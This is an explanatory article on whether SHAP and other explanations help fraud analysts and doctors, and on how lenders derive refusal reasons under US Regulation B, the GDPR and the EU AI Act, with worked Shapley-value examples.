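The risk score saved the analysts 28 seconds per order. Adding SHAP slowed them by 16 seconds and did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the apparent fall in frauds caught could be due to chance. The analysts felt surer of their decisions with real explanations than with the score alone, but they did about as well with randomly chosen features as with real explanations. They saw SHAP first and the random features later, so some of the difference in speed between the two may be due to practice.

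An earlier experiment with the same three analysts found that explanations made them more accurate. But half of the orders were fraudulent, and all mistakes counted equally, whatever the value of the order. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that these simplifications made explanations look more useful than they are.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues reached mostly the same conclusion in a larger study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (April 2026). They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, using cases from five datasets, among them the FICO home-equity loans. They compared eight versions of Shapley values on otherwise identical screens, and none reliably improved accuracy.

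Conditional Shapley values, which can give credit to features the model doesn't use, raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation. Interventional values raised them by only 11%, which could be chance. The study can't rule out small effects on accuracy. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with conditional values could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 85%. The two fraud studies are not fully independent, because they share researchers from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

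Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that common automatic tests of explanations, such as removing the top-ranked features and observing how the prediction changes, could not identify the explanations people found clear. Explanations that concentrated importance on a few features made people less confident, although researchers often assume that such explanations are easier to use.

There is less evidence from doctors. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten doctors looked at three patient cases each and rated SHAP summary charts 4.5 out of 5 and LIME 3.1. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), six clinicians compared two prostate cancer models for 216 patients, using only SHAP charts. Both studies asked doctors what they preferred, but the fraud analysts' results show that people can prefer an explanation without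 making better decisions with it.

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe one study that measured medical decisions. Five anaesthetists became better at predicting dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery when they had a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation. However, the study did not test the prediction alone, so the prediction may account for the whole improvement.

These results fit the view that explanations are more useful to developers looking for faults than to people making individual decisions, though even developers missed most of the planted errors. Analysts worked faster with the risk score alone, which is encouraging for people who would rely on testing. But when a person makes the final decision, testing the model alone is not enough, because people may adjust its good predictions and accept its bad ones.

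### What a refused borrower is entitled to know

A refused borrower wants to know whether the lender made a mistake and what they could change. In the United States, Regulation B gives them some help by requiring the lender to state its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not specific enough. The rule's official interpretations suggest that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and they do not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can therefore name credit use as a reason without saying how much would have been acceptable.

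Sudjianto and Burakov note that the interpretations describe two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant did worst relative to that group.

Even a five-line scorecard requires this choice. On the FICO scorecard, where more points mean more risk, the applicant with ten points received six for the external risk estimate, two for having few satisfactory accounts and two for a recent inquiry. The averages in the next table are invented.

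| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, narrow passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Few satisfactory accounts | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recent inquiry | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The main reason for refusal depends on whom the applicant is compared with. It is the risk estimate when the comparison is with all applicants, where the gap is three points, and the small number of accounts when it is with those who narrowly passed, where the gap is 1.5 points. A readable model therefore doesn't settle which reason comes first. An applicant who has the scorecard can ignore the ranking and work out which changes would have been enough, but US law doesn't entitle applicants to the scorecard.

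### Turning Shapley values into reasons

With boosted trees, the lender can't simply subtract points, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. Sudjianto and Burakov use a method in which the lender starts with the record of someone who narrowly passed and replaces its parts, one at a time, with the refused applicant's. The lender notes how much each replacement raises the predicted risk, averages over all possible orders, and repeats this for 50 people who passed. The part with the highest average is the leading reason. With six parts, this takes 64 predictions per comparison, or 3,200 per refused applicant.

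Balance, limit and utilisation are scored together as revolving credit, so if that group ranks highest, the lender still has to decide which of the three to name in the notice. Adding up the three features' ordinary SHAP scores doesn't solve this, and the sum generally differs from the score they get as a group.

The choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values matters here too. Suppose a model's score is simply the applicant's level of missed payments, and the model ignores recent inquiries. Both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An applicant has a level of 1 for missed payments and 1.2 for inquiries. The conditional values are

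- missed payments: 1 − (0.45 × 1.2) = 0.46
- recent inquiries: 0.45 × 1.2 = 0.54

A lender that used these values would give inquiries as its main reason, although the model does not use them. Regulation B requires the reasons to relate to factors the lender considered or scored, so the lender's notice would be wrong. Interventional values would assign all the importance to missed payments.

Even with interventional values, the main reason can change with the comparison group. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, changing the group switched one applicant's main reason from missed payments to revolving credit. The main reason may also change when the lender retrains the model.

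A factor may also be a correct reason for refusal but add little information about default. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example in which the rest of an applicant's record implies a 10% risk of default, and adding revolving credit raises it to 20%. Revolving credit is informative here because it raises the odds of default by a factor of 2.25. For another applicant, missed payments might already have revealed the same financial trouble, and revolving credit would then add almost nothing. If the model still gave it a lot of weight, the lender should name it in the notice.

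### The European rules

By November 2024, 54% of European banks were using AI to assess borrowers, according to a European Banking Authority figure cited in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025).

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a company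 might meet the requirement by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

Rudin had complained that European law did not clearly require explanations to be accurate. The words "actually applied" partly address that complaint, and they make it harder to defend a surrogate that reaches the same decision for different reasons. The court's suggestion also favours "what if" tests over a list of Shapley values, which does not show what would have changed the result. A short scorecard with a plain explanation would probably satisfy the court more easily than either.

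The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain AI systems has a serious adverse effect on them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It was originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, so the timetable may have changed.

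### What lenders could do

A lender can use SHAP to build a readable model rather than to write the notice. Using LendingClub data, Schwartz and colleagues ranked the features of a boosted-tree model with SHAP and trained readable models, including an EBM, on the top ten. They report accuracy comparable to that of the original model, which used about 87 features. The lender could then take its reasons for refusing an applicant from the EBM's own curves. The choice between correlated features may still be arbitrary, so Schwartz and colleagues add correlation checks and expert review.

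A lender that prefers to rely on testing cannot meet these legal duties by reporting an error rate, but it can test its reasons as well as its predictions. For each refused applicant, it could change the features named in the notice to values typical of approved applicants, adjust any figures that depend on them, and run the model again. If the model still refuses most of them, the reasons may be accurate, but they are of little help to applicants who want to be approved next time.
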